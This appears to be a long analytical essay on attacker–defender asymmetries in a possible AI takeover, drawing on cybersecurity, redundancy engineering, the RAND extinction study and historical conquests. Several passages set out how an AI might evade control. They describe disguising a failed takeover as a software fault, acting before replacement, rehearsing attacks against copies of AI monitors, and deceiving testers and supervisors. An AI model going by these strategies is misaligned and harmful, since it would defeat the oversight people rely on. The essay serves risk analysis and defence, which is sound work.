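The surrenders in these models are a poor guide to how humanity would behave, because defenders who give up keep whatever they have not spent, and it is worth as much to them as before. People who had permanently lost control of their future might have little use for their savings, and so little reason to hold anything back. The fixed budgets of the first example are therefore more realistic, but even there, a defender with the same budget as the attacker lost 99.9 percent of the time.

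### When the attacker cannot afford to fail

A single attack usually has many steps, and the attacker must get through all of them, so the defenders can stop it by blocking any one. Suppose a route to takeover has ten steps and the attacker gets through each one with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The whole route then succeeds with probability 0.8¹⁰, or 10.7 percent.

A cyberattacker often has to succeed at several stages, such as reaching a computer without setting off the firewall, installing software without setting off the antivirus program and sending data out without looking unusual. Lohn notes that a mistake at any stage can ruin the attack. There are exceptions, such as the Heartbleed flaw of 2014, which let attackers read other users' private information directly from servers. Those servers had to be open to the public to do their job, so there was little else in the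 way.

Both halves of the argument can be true, because an attacker has to get through every step of a route but needs only one route to work. Suppose there are ten independent routes like the one above. If a failure doesn't hinder later attempts, the attacker can try all ten, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − 0.107)¹⁰, or 68 percent. If defenders find the attacker and shut it down after its first failure, it never gets to try a second route, so its chance of success is still 10.7 percent, however many other routes are open.

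In a case between these extremes, the attacker tries the ten routes in turn, and after each failure the defenders have some chance of stopping the attempt for good.

| Chance that a failure ends the attempt | Chance that the attacker succeeds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 68% |
| 10% | 48% |
| 20% | 36% |
| 50% | 19% |
| 100% | 11% |

An attacker with unlimited routes is certain to succeed eventually if failure has no consequences. But if each failure has an even chance of ending the attempt, the attacker's chance of success is 19 percent, the same as with ten routes. Defenders are therefore hardly worse off with thousands of imperfectly guarded routes than with ten. They gain much more by giving failure serious consequences for the attacker than by blocking a few more routes.

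The answer therefore depends mainly on which side can fail without serious loss. Ordinary hackers usually can, because a failed break-in does them little harm unless it reveals their methods or equipment. An AI that failed at a takeover would probably lose more. Its developer might switch it off, other companies might search their computers for copies, and governments might restrict similar systems. These responses all depend on somebody noticing the failure and recognizing it as a takeover attempt, so the AI would lose nothing if the attempt looked like an ordinary software fault.

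An AI may act early despite the prospect of being shut down. otto.barten and Martin think that an AI which expected its developer to delete it anyway might reasonably attempt a takeover that was unlikely to succeed. They quote the philosopher Toby Ord, who reasons that a model due to be replaced within months may have to act as soon as it has any chance of winning. An AI might also overrate its chances, or pursue some smaller goal without thinking about takeover. Early attempts of this kind would be more likely to fail, and each failure would give the defenders a warning.

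There may also be more than one attacker. If ten separate AI systems each make a single attempt, and each attempt has a 10.7 percent chance of success, at least one succeeds 68 percent of the time, even though every failure is fatal to the system that made it. The defenders regain the better odds only if they respond to one system's failure by stopping the others, which is hard if the systems belong to rival companies or countries.

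All these results depend heavily on the assumed figure of 0.8. An attacker who gets through each step with probability 0.95 completes a ten-step route about 60 percent of the time on the first try, and penalizing failure then helps the defender much less. The steps also might not be independent. A stolen master password, for example, could get an attacker through several at once.

### How many responses does a defender need?

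The defender's burden has a formal basis in cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set out a law of requisite variety. The law uses a table with a row for each disturbance that might strike a system, a column for each response available to its defender, and the resulting outcome in each cell. If no response gives the same outcome for two different disturbances, then with r disturbances and c responses, even the best choice of responses leaves at least r/c different outcomes.

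Suppose the defender keeps the number of possible outcomes to k. Each response gives a different outcome for each disturbance, so it can work against at most k disturbances, and all c responses together can work against at most c × k. They have to cover all r disturbances, so k must be at least r/c. With twelve kinds of attack and three responses, there will be at least four outcomes. A defender who will accept only one outcome, such as humanity remaining in control, needs twelve responses.

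The assumption about the table matters because real responses often give the same outcome for different threats. A stored generator works no matter what cut the power, and disconnecting an infected machine can stop many different viruses from spreading. If the twelve kinds of attack fall into three groups, and a single response deals with every attack in a group, then three responses are enough. The defender has to tell the groups apart, but doesn't have to know which attack within a group is under way or have thought of it beforehand. Ashby's law therefore does not require a separate plan for every contingency.

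An intelligent attacker will still look for a threat outside all the groups. Lohn imagines a defensive AI that finds and fixes a million weaknesses while a less capable attacker finds only a thousand. If any of the thousand is not among the million, the attacker may have a way in. Suppose each weakness the attacker finds has an independent 99.9 percent chance of having already been fixed. The chance that at least one remains unfixed is then 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent.

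This treats the two searches as random draws from the same pool. If the defender's stronger system instead finds everything the attacker's weaker one can find and more, the attacker gains nothing from its thousand discoveries, and Lohn concludes that the attacker would need to be as capable as the defender. An attack may also require several unfixed weaknesses at once. And defenders can remove whole classes of weakness without finding each example, by designing software so that they can prove certain errors impossible.

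Defenses can also interfere with each other, so covering one contingency may open another. The Course Correct gives the example of a country that builds impenetrable walls against two hostile neighbors. One neighbor has a stockpile of contagious biological weapons that it never dared to use, for fear that the disease would spread back across the border. The walls remove that fear and so make a biological attack more likely, which a defender would miss by considering only the threats that the walls stop.

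Ashby's law applies to attackers as well. An AI that wants lasting dominance would need an answer to every kind of resistance after seizing power. It may not need many different answers, because killing everyone would end all resistance at once, if the AI could do it and could manage without people afterward.

### Asymmetries in both directions

Attackers and defenders differ in more ways than the attacker's need for only one success. Lohn reviewed the literature on cyber conflict and collected nine arguments that defenders have the advantage and nine that attackers do. The arguments in each row below are not paired with each other.

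| In the defender's favor | In the attacker's favor |
|---|---|
| Defenders design the systems and networks | Attackers need only one success |
| Defenders can limit damage and recover | Attackers choose when to strike |
| Defenders can watch their own networks | Attackers choose whom to strike |
| Defenders can install more computing power on site | Attackers choose their goals |
| Attackers must get through all the defenses | Targets are easy to find |
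| There are more defenders than attackers | Defenders must keep their systems running |
| Attacks take time | Defenders have more bureaucracy |
| Attacks risk retaliation | Defenders repeat the same weaknesses in many systems |
| Attackers lack legitimacy | Many systems depend on a few shared components |

Counting the arguments can't settle the question, because some are much more important than others. Lohn says scholars seem to lean toward the view that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict but have not reached a consensus. He expects AI to strengthen some arguments and weaken others, though he calls his assessments preliminary.

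Some of the attacker's advantages come from not having to predict anything. A hacker can wait until a cold winter makes a power cut especially harmful, or until someone publishes a flaw that most companies have not yet fixed. After breaking in, the hacker can look around before deciding whether to steal data or shut the system down. Defenders have to be ready for all of these possibilities at once.

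Being able to choose victims helps an AI seeking dominance less than it helps a criminal gang. A gang that wants a ransom can pass over a well-protected hospital and attack one with old software. An AI that wants to rule the world can start with the easiest targets, but it eventually has to overcome, outlast or win over everybody who could stop it, including the people with the best defenses.

Defenders also have advantages that don't require prediction. They can change their own networks at any time, so a way in may disappear just before an intruder uses it. They can search a gigabyte of software for flaws on their own powerful computers, whereas an intruder that did this inside their network, or sent the data elsewhere, would risk being detected. When one defender discovers a new method of attack, thousands of others can learn of it quickly, often automatically, while attackers who share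 their methods risk informing the defenders.

But defenders have to keep services running while they do all this. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world and grounded airlines, with no attacker involved. A failed attack may expose the attacker, but a defender who disconnects machines at every suspicion could damage the services they are trying to protect as much as an intruder would.

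Legitimacy can also either help or hinder the defender. Lohn thinks it helps, because almost all cyberattacks are illegal and attackers risk losing public support. otto.barten and Martin worry that an AI working for humans would have to obey the law while its opponent could hack into computers, steal money and hire people to do its work. They grant that the lawful side may have more money and staff, greater credibility and the cooperation of the authorities. But a security company has few powers outside its clients' computers, and an army that acts abroad may start a war. An AI police force could act only in its own territory and only after somebody had broken a law, so it would have no grounds to stop an AI that took over legally, for instance by persuading people to hand it control.

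## Does redundancy hold against an opponent who picks the target?

In contests over many targets, a defender does better with several facilities for each essential function, but only if the facilities do not all share a weakness. Redundancy means having several components that can do the same job, so that one failure is not fatal. It needs no forecast. For example, a driver with two separate brake circuits can stop the car when either one fails, without having known which would fail or why. Jonathan Bendor, quoted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, calculates that if each circuit fails one time in ten, independently of the other, both fail one time in a hundred. A third such circuit reduces the chance of losing all braking to one in a thousand.

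*When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) credits John von Neumann, who proved the minimax theorem, with introducing redundancy into the design of complex machines. In 1956 he was working out how to build a reliable computer from thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes. He proposed giving the same data to several identical machines and accepting the majority result. If three machines each err one time in ten, independently of one another, two or more will err at once only 2.8 percent of the time.

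Redundancy also lets engineers claim a reliability they could never demonstrate in a laboratory. American regulators require that a safety-critical part of an airliner fail no more than once in a billion hours, which is far too long to test. Engineers can instead measure how often each component fails and multiply the rates. Two components that each fail once in 10,000 flights would fail together once in 100 million.

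### Failures with a shared cause

Multiplying the probabilities gives the right answer only if the failures are independent, meaning that the failure of one component makes the failure of another no more likely. Suppose a hospital has three generators, each of which fails to start one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a thousand times. Now suppose that a tenth of each generator's failures come from contaminated fuel, which stops all three at once. The fuel is then bad 1 percent of the time. The rest of the time, each generator fails by itself with probability 0.09/0.99, or 1/11. The chance that all three fail is

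0.01 + 0.99 × (1/11)³ ≈ 0.0107

or about 1.07 percent, more than ten times as high as before, although each generator is exactly as reliable as it was. Bad fuel is an example of common-cause failure, the failure of several backups at once from one shared weakness.

| Generators | All fail, if independent | All fail, if a tenth of failures share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
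| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.007% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1.000% |

Adding generators never brings the last column below 1 percent. A hospital with three generators would gain almost nothing from a fourth, but halving the risk of bad fuel would cut its chance of losing all power to about 0.6 percent.

These figures describe accidents. An attacker who knows that the generators share a fuel tank can contaminate it, and all the generators will fail together. The hospital's safety then depends on whether the attacker can find and reach the tank, and buying more generators doesn't make that harder. Redundancy still helps against an attacker who has to break into three guarded rooms and disable each generator separately.

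People often discover a shared cause of failure only after it has done damage. In June 1982, volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways Boeing 747 over the Indian Ocean. The aircraft could fly on one engine, and the industry thought a quadruple failure so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of one as an instrument fault. The engines restarted after the aircraft glided down out of the ash. In 1996, the guidance computer of the Ariane 5 rocket produced a number too large for it to handle and shut down. Its identical backup shut down for the same reason, and the rocket broke apart. Downer also describes a Lockheed airliner on which the same maintenance staff had left the oil seals out of all three engines.

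These failures were accidents, but someone who studied the systems closely could have planned something similar. Backups also sit idle most of the time, so they can break without anyone noticing. American regulators criticized the Boeing 737's rudder control in 1995 because its reserve part could fail undetected, leaving the aircraft one more fault away from disaster. An attacker could disable the backups months before touching the main system. Regular testing would catch some of this sabotage, even if the testers didn't suspect an attack.

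Something must also detect the first failure and bring in the backup. If engineers duplicate that mechanism, they need another to choose between the duplicates, so at some point they have to rely on a single device or person. In 1989, a British Midland airliner crashed with one engine on fire after the pilot shut down the other. Investigators think somebody had miswired the warning system. An attacker who could falsify such warnings would not need to damage the second engine.

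### Backups that differ

Engineers try to avoid shared causes of failure by making the backups different. According to Right Attitudes (2020), a blog, Airbus aircraft with electronic flight controls carry five flight control computers and can fly on any one of them. The three primary computers have different processors and suppliers from the two secondary ones, and separate teams wrote the software for each kind in different programming languages. If Ariane 5's backup had differed in this way, it might have handled the oversized number.

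Using different designs costs more than duplicating one, but it needs no more prediction. The designers don't have to know which programming error will occur, only that two teams are less likely to make the same one. Downer reports that in experiments, diverse designs were safer than identical ones but less safe than fully independent ones would have been. Engineers with similar training tend to solve a problem in similar ways, and all their designs have to work in the same environment. If every team designs its engine to survive a four-pound bird, a twenty-pound swan may wreck all the engines.

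Backups can help more if they rely on different information. Some aircraft measure their altitude by air pressure, radar and satellite, and jamming the satellite signal does not affect the air pressure measurement. But violent shaking or a person with access to the cockpit could still damage all three instruments. Defenders can remove the shared causes of failure they have thought of, and variety gives them some protection against the rest, but they cannot check that none remain.

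### Networks and their hubs

An attacker can also gain from choosing which parts to destroy, even if the parts share no flaw. Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000), in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, simulated the loss of points, or nodes, from two kinds of network, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In the first kind, links connected nodes at random, so most nodes had about four links. In the second, called scale-free, each new node was more likely to link to nodes that already had many links, so a handful of nodes became hubs and most had few links.

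The study measured the average number of links on the shortest route between two nodes. In the scale-free network, this distance did not change when 5 percent of the nodes failed at random, because nearly all of those nodes had few links. Removing the 5 percent with the most links doubled it. The network broke into small pieces once about 18 percent of its nodes had been removed, starting with the most linked.

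They then ran the same test on a map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes. Randomly removing 2.5 percent of the nodes had no effect on the distance between nodes, but removing the best-connected 2.5 percent more than tripled it. Removing about 3 percent of the nodes, starting with the best-connected, broke the map into small, disconnected pieces. For a sample of 325,729 web pages, this happened at 6.7 percent. In *Statistical mechanics of complex networks*, Albert and Barabási describe a similar contrast in food webs, which should survive the random loss of most of their species but collapse after losing the best-connected fifth.

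At least one of the simulated figures looks wrong. In their preprint, Albert and colleagues report that the evenly linked network breaks apart after losing 28 percent of its nodes, whether the losses are random or deliberate. But a random network holds together as long as its surviving nodes keep more than one link each on average, so one that starts with an average of four links per node should survive the random loss of up to 75 percent of its nodes. This does not affect the contrast between random and deliberate losses in the scale-free network, but it is a reason not to rely on the exact thresholds.

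Other researchers have disputed whether the result applies to the real Internet. *Another view of the Internet's fragility* (2005) reports that John Doyle and colleagues compared the scale-free models with the Internet's routers, the machines that direct its traffic, and found that the Internet lacked most of the features the models predicted. Their own model had no vulnerable central hubs, as Greene explained in *Science News*. The nodes in the 6,209-node map were whole networks, such as those of service providers, rather than routers. *Towards a Theory of Scale-Free Graphs* argues that it makes little sense to speak of physically attacking a node in a map of business relationships between providers. The simulation also left out the way the Internet detects a broken connection and sends traffic around it.

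So it would be wrong to conclude that someone could break the Internet by destroying 3 percent of it. But the criticism doesn't undermine the more general result that we can't infer from a network's record of coping with random failures how it would cope with an attacker who knows where its hubs are, if it has any. To find out, a defender needs an accurate map that includes how the network responds to damage.

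### Robust to what the designer expected

Carlson and Doyle argue in *Highly Optimized Tolerance* that design and evolution both produce systems that are efficient and withstand the disturbances they were built for, but are extremely sensitive to design flaws and unexpected disturbances. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013) gives the example of Internet servers, which cope well with large swings in traffic but badly with bugs in the network software.

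Their standard model is a forest in which the designer places firebreaks where sparks are likely to fall. In a simplified version, the forest has 500 trees in the west and 500 in the east, and nine sparks in ten fall in the west. The forester can divide the forest into twenty plots, and a spark burns every tree in the plot where it lands. The best plan has fifteen plots in the west, with about 33 trees each, and five in the east, with 100 each. A spark then burns an average of 0.9 × 33.3 + 0.1 × 100, or 40 trees. With ten plots on each side, every spark would burn 50.

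If the forester relies on the forecast, an arsonist who has seen the forest will go east and burn 100 trees. The even layout needs little prediction, since it limits the loss to 50 trees wherever the fire starts. Using the forecast therefore saves ten trees per accidental fire but doubles the damage an arsonist can do.

The choice depends on which fires the forester expects and how bad the worst one would be. *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* replies to Carlson and Doyle that a designer can design against total ruin, and that the resulting system is more robust even if nobody makes an error. Giving up some average performance for this protection seems reasonable when the possible loss is permanent, as disempowerment would be. A company or government that has spent decades cutting costs based on good forecasts of ordinary demand has probably been giving up such protection.

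The same reasoning applies to an attacker. An AI that planned very efficiently around the resistance it expected might fail badly against another kind.

### When extra guards reduce security

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts called for more guards at American nuclear facilities. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that this could make the facilities less secure, because extra components can introduce new failures.

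Aircraft engines provide a simple case. An extra engine can keep an aircraft flying, but it can also explode. Downer imagines an aircraft that can fly on one engine, where each engine fails one time in ten and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. With n engines, the chance of disaster is

1 − 0.99ⁿ + 0.09ⁿ

where the first two terms give the chance of an explosion and the last is the chance that every engine stops without one. This comes to 10 percent with one engine, 2.8 percent with two, 3.0 percent with three and 3.9 percent with four. Boeing used similar reasoning, with far better engines, when it chose two for the 777.

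Adding guards raises the chance that at least one secretly works for the attackers. If one recruit in a hundred is a traitor, a force of five has a 5 percent chance of including at least one, and a force of twenty has an 18 percent chance. But Bunn (2004) argues in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that a larger force is also better able to survive a traitor. One traitor among five guards could be disastrous against three attackers, but one among twenty should make little difference. A larger force also makes it possible to require that two people always be present wherever one could cause a catastrophe. If recruits turn traitor independently, the chance that both members of a given pair are traitors is 1 in 10,000.

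Guards may also try less hard when they expect others to do the work. In Sagan's example, a lone guard is 75 percent effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead assumed that each additional guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, or by 0.95. The table shows the chance that at least one guard stops the attack under each assumption.

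| Guards | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

With six guards, Sagan's force is useless, while the last force is nearly perfect. Bunn thinks multiplication is more plausible, since many facilities around the world employ large forces, but says no public data show how strong the effect is. Extra guards could even make each guard more effective. Guards at some American plants said they would probably run from an attack because they were hopelessly outgunned, and they might stand and fight if there were more of them. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a general security system and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms. Shared failures could make extra guards counterproductive,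 and shirking made them less efficient.

Sagan's remaining mechanism is overconfidence. Two rubber rings sealed a joint in the space shuttle *Challenger*'s booster rocket, so that the second would hold if the first leaked. On the night before the launch in January 1986, four managers at the company that made the booster wanted to wait for warmer weather. They changed their minds after an official reminded them of the second ring. The cold had stiffened both rings, so the backup didn't prevent the accident, and the shuttle was destroyed. By Sagan's account, having a second ring helped persuade people to launch.

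Diverse backups address only part of this. A second seal made of a cold-tolerant material might have saved *Challenger*, and guards from separate agencies are less likely to include friends of the same traitor. But variety does not stop people from shirking or taking more risks because they feel protected.

### Relying on the same few AI systems

Two human guards have separate minds even if they had the same training, but two copies of an AI model have the same weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds. Whatever fools one copy will often fool the other, so requiring two AI systems to approve every dangerous action adds little protection if both are copies of one model. Models from different companies should differ more, but they may still make many of the same mistakes if the companies trained them on similar data with similar methods.

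Suppose three AI monitors check an agent's actions and each misses one attack in ten. As with the generators, 0.1 percent of attacks get past all three if the monitors' mistakes are independent, and 1.07 percent do if a tenth of the mistakes are shared. An attacker with private copies of the monitors can rehearse different attacks until one works, which would take about 1,000 tries on average if the mistakes are independent and 93 if a tenth are shared. Using six monitors instead of three would raise those averages to a million and only about 100.

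An AI might be able to rehearse an attack a thousand times quickly, so even independent monitors may not stop an attacker that can practice on them. If its first attempt has to be against the real monitors, they catch it about 99 percent of the time, even when they share some mistakes. Keeping the monitors secret may help more than adding another one. Secrecy is harder if every company uses the same few publicly available models.

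Shared suppliers create a similar problem on a larger scale. Suppose a hundred hospitals each have contracts with two of three AI suppliers, so that no single supplier's failure would leave any hospital without service. If the choices are spread evenly, an attacker who disables two suppliers cuts off a third of the hospitals at once. If all three suppliers rent their computers from one cloud company, an attacker who disables that company cuts off every hospital. A hospital could not discover this shared dependence from its own contracts. The faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024 disrupted many otherwise unrelated organizations at once because they ran the same security software.

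Using more suppliers helps keep a service running, but it also makes a secret harder to protect, because an attacker needs to breach only one of them. If two suppliers each have an independent 10 percent chance of a serious break-in that takes them down, the chance that both go down is only 1 percent. But if each holds a full set of patient records, the chance that an attacker steals the records is 19 percent, compared with 10 percent for a single supplier. Defenders would therefore want many ways to restore a power grid and very few places where somebody could obtain a deadly pathogen.

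An attacker that copies itself faces the same tradeoff. Thousands of copies in different countries would be hard to switch off one by one, but if they were identical, defenders who found a flaw in one could use it against all of them. The defenders would have to find that flaw while the attacker was looking for flaws in their defenses. An AI could vary its copies to avoid shared flaws, but the copies might then end up with different goals.

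### Four ways to survive

The same questions arise about humanity's defenses as a whole. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four ways in which humanity might avoid destruction by AI:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI systems exist, but their goals do not lead them to destroy humanity.
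- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable AI systems that have such goals.

They treat these as four layers of safety, any one of which is enough. By destruction they mean extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, or the loss of people's power to make meaningful choices. They do not count an AI that governs humanity but leaves people free in their personal lives, so their estimates leave out some forms of disempowerment.

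To estimate the chance of destruction, they multiply the chances that each of the four layers fails. If each layer has an even chance of holding, the result is 0.5⁴, or 6.25 percent. It falls to 0.01 percent if each layer has a 90 percent chance of holding, and rises to 66 percent if each has only a 10 percent chance. They consider the 90 percent figure unreasonably confident and conclude that the risk is significant, at least 5 percent or so.

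The multiplication doesn't assume that the layers are independent, because each figure is the chance that a layer holds given that all the earlier ones have failed. The danger is that people will estimate each layer by itself and then multiply those estimates as if they were conditional.

Suppose destruction requires four layers of defense to fail, and the world is equally likely to be easy, where each layer holds with probability 0.9, or hard, where each holds with probability 0.1. The hard world might be one where AI improves so fast that governments and researchers have little time to respond. Before anyone knows which world this is, each layer has a 50 percent chance of failing, so treating the failures as independent gives a 6.25 percent chance of destruction. The true chance is about 33 percent, the average of 0.01 percent in the easy world and 66 percent in the hard one. It is higher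 because the failure of one layer is evidence that the world is hard, which lowers the chance that the next layer holds from 50 percent to 18 percent.

Cappelen and colleagues say that each story faces separate challenges, but later acknowledge that those facing alignment and oversight overlap. If AI systems and people are in conflict over resources and control, the systems are more likely to have dangerous goals and will also be harder to supervise. Alignment and oversight also both rely on safety methods that could fail, and even a small chance of failure adds up over thousands of years.

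One layer's success can also weaken another. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety system stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because no disaster occurs, nobody bans further research, and ten years later a more powerful AI gets past the safety system and destroys humanity. Without the safety system, the first AI would have destroyed the city, but the survivors might have agreed on a ban. They conclude that preventing an accident can have this hidden downside, not that people should allow accidents. They suggest working harder to ensure that accidents and near misses lead to a ban. They also expect developers to respond to safe systems by building more powerful ones, much as the managers in Sagan's account responded to the second seal.

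An intelligent opponent could also attack several layers at once. An AI that was good at deceiving people might argue against a ban, pretend during testing to have harmless goals, and hide its plans from its supervisors, so these three layers could all fail for the same reason. A scientific barrier would hold however clever or persuasive the AI was. The other three layers would be more independent if some of the supervision did not depend on trusting what the AI said. For example, people could control its electricity supply and be able to cut it off without asking another AI for advice.

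## Are dispersed people and institutions hard to subdue?

Dispersal means spreading people, assets or authority so that no single blow reaches them all. It differs from redundancy, since two backup generators in the same basement are redundant but not dispersed. Like redundancy, it needs little prediction, because a government that stores grain in forty towns doesn't have to know which town will burn.

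A society's people can be dispersed while its government and supplies are concentrated in a few places. Millions of farmers on scattered farms may all obey one king and depend on one port for their fuel. An attacker would have to reach every farm to kill them all, but may only need to control the king or the port to rule them.

### Killing everyone

In 2025, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published a study of whether AI could cause human extinction. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer writes that the team tried to disprove its own starting hypothesis, which was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat because people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. The team asked whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try, and a catastrophe that left survivors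 did not count as extinction.

RAND's team found no plausible way for an AI to cause human extinction through nuclear war. The world's nine nuclear powers have more than 12,000 warheads, but that is too few to hit everybody directly or to irradiate all the usable farmland. Even if an AI aimed them at the places with the most fuel to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) summarizes the three ways the team thought AI might bring about a nuclear attack: a government might give AI a part in launch decisions, an AI might deceive the people who make those decisions, or it might break into the control systems.

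Disease was a more serious threat. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To reduce eight billion people to five thousand, a disease would have to spare only one person in 1.6 million. The team still thought somebody could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone it reached, and that an AI could spread it around the world quickly. The main obstacle would be communities that isolated themselves when they heard of the outbreak. The AI would have to find and kill these people after most of the workers who kept its power stations running had died. The team could not tell whether the AI was likely to succeed, but did not rule it out.

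The last scenario was deliberate heating of the planet. Carbon dioxide would not be enough, because survivors could move toward the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic people make each year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. Dispersal would not protect people, because everyone shares one atmosphere. The study called this scenario a true extinction threat and a possible refutation of its hypothesis, although it was unclear what part AI would play.

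Vermeer says an AI would need four things to succeed in any of these scenarios: the goal of causing extinction, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to get human help and hide its actions for long enough, and a way to keep going without people. He concludes that extinction would be very hard to cause but not impossible. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the academic literature, likewise says that extinction may seem unlikely but cannot be ruled out.

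An attacker could also combine methods. According to the study, a pathogen might not have to kill more than 99 percent of people if nuclear weapons then struck the places where survivors had gathered. An AI that was much better than people at inventing weapons might also find a method outside the three scenarios. The case for dispersal does not depend entirely on those scenarios, though, because an attacker seeking extinction must reach every group of people, and a method fails if it leaves even a few thousand alive in one remote valley.

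### Ruling without killing everyone

Critics of the RAND study reply that conquerors seldom need to kill everybody. On May 14, 1940, four days after Germany invaded the Netherlands, German bombers destroyed the center of Rotterdam and killed around a thousand people, roughly one in every nine thousand of the country's inhabitants. The Germans threatened to do the same to Utrecht, and the Dutch commander surrendered that day. Other defeats had also led to the surrender, but the case still shows that an attacker can subdue a population by killing a small fraction of it.

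The critics add that an AI which already held control would be in no hurry. Suppose a thousand hidden communities have survived, and the AI has a 10 percent chance each year of finding and destroying each one. After 66 years, fewer than one would be left on average. Starting with ten thousand communities would add only about 22 years. To last indefinitely, the survivors would have to start new communities as fast as the AI destroyed old ones, increasing the number left each year by about 11 percent.

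Control would also remove most of the obstacles that the RAND team described. An AI that ruled the world could build machines to maintain its power stations before it harmed anyone. It could order factories to produce the heat-trapping gases, with little need to hide their purpose. Dispersal therefore protects people much better from sudden extinction than from disempowerment, and once they are disempowered, it may not prevent extinction for long.

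The reply assumes that the AI has already gained control, which is the harder part to explain. The Dutch queen and her ministers had left for London before the Dutch army surrendered to Germany, and they continued the war from there with the Dutch navy and colonial revenues. Germany ruled the Netherlands for five years, but it never captured the whole Dutch state, and lost the country when its other enemies defeated it. An AI's ability to hold on to what it seized would similarly depend on how much remained outside its reach.

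### Spreading out physical assets

Dispersing equipment limits the damage from one attack but creates more places to guard. Suppose a country has twelve spare transformers and needs any six to restore its power grid. If it keeps them all in one warehouse, with guards who stop 95 percent of raids, a single raid has a 5 percent chance of destroying them all. If it keeps one in each of twelve warehouses, an attacker has to destroy at least seven to prevent the grid from being restored.

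This is an improvement only if the country doesn't spread its guards too thinly. If each small warehouse can stop 80 percent of raids, an attacker who raids all twelve at once has a 0.4 percent chance of destroying seven or more. If each can stop only half, that chance rises to 39 percent, and the country would have been safer with one warehouse. A human gang might struggle to raid all twelve on the same night, but an AI might not if it could do the damage through computers.

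Dispersed assets also need connections, which an attacker can target instead. After heavy bombing in early 1944, Germany moved much of its aircraft production into many smaller sites, and output kept rising for months. But the sites depended on railways to carry parts between them, and Allied attacks on the railways then seriously harmed production. Today, a cloud provider shared by dispersed organizations can be a similar weak point.

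### Many centers of decision

Polycentric governance has many centers of decision, each able to act on some matters without the others' permission. In 1961, Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren used the idea to describe American metropolitan areas, where separate towns, counties and special districts provide water, schools and police. They argued that overlapping authorities could work well by competing, making contracts with each other and settling disputes, although critics had seen these areas as chaotic.

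Dispersal is attractive as a defense against takeover because an attacker cannot gain everything by bribing, deceiving or replacing one leader. If an AI wins over one country's health ministry, other countries still have their own ministries, and some may notice what has happened. The defenders don't have to predict which institution the attacker will target. Institutions can also try different precautions, so they need not all make the same mistake.

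How much dispersal helps depends on what each center can do alone. Suppose there are nine centers, and an attacker has an equal and independent chance of capturing each.

| What the attacker needs | 20% chance at each | 60% chance at each |
|---|---|---|
| One central authority, with no others | 20% | 60% |
| Any one of nine centers | 87% | 99.97% |
| A majority of the nine | 2% | 73% |
| All nine | 0.00005% | 1% |

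If the attacker needs a majority, dividing authority cuts its chances from 20 percent to 2 percent when each center is fairly hard to capture. When each is easy to capture, division raises the attacker's chances, because it can fail at a few centers and will probably still capture most of them. If the attacker needs only one center, division helps it in both cases. For example, if a hundred governments can each license a laboratory that makes deadly viruses, or let an escaped AI run on their computers, the most careless or corrupt of them can endanger the rest.

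Joint action is also slow. Suppose that 27 governments must all agree before they disconnect a dangerous system, and each independently has a 90 percent chance of agreeing within a week. The chance that all of them agree within the week is only about 6 percent. To delay the decision, an attacker would need to capture just one government. Letting each government disconnect the system on its own territory avoids this problem, but the system may then keep running elsewhere.

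Defenders can reduce these drawbacks by using different rules for different decisions. They could let any center shut down a dangerous system within its reach, but require several to agree before anybody gives an AI control of weapons. No rule removes the further danger that an attacker may set the centers against each other.

### Conquest in the Americas

The Spanish conquests are the standard examples of small forces that subdued very large populations. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers. In November he entered Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, and took its ruler, Moctezuma, captive, but this did not give him control of the empire. In June 1520 the city rose against the Spaniards, Moctezuma died, and Cortés lost hundreds of men as he fled.

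He came back in 1521 with about 900 Spaniards and tens of thousands of native allies. Many of the allies were from Tlaxcala, a neighboring state that the Aztecs had fought for generations but never conquered. By then smallpox had reached the capital and killed Moctezuma's successor. Tenochtitlan stood on an island in a lake, so the besiegers could cut its aqueduct and use boats to block its supplies. The city fell after nearly three months.

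Francisco Pizarro had 168 men when he met the Inca ruler Atahualpa in the Andes in November 1532. An epidemic, probably smallpox, had killed an earlier emperor, and Atahualpa had just won a civil war over the succession. The Spaniards seized him in a surprise attack and gave orders through him for eight months. They executed him in 1533 and occupied the capital, Cusco, a few months later. Peoples who resented Inca rule, such as the Huanca and the Cañari, fought alongside the Spaniards.

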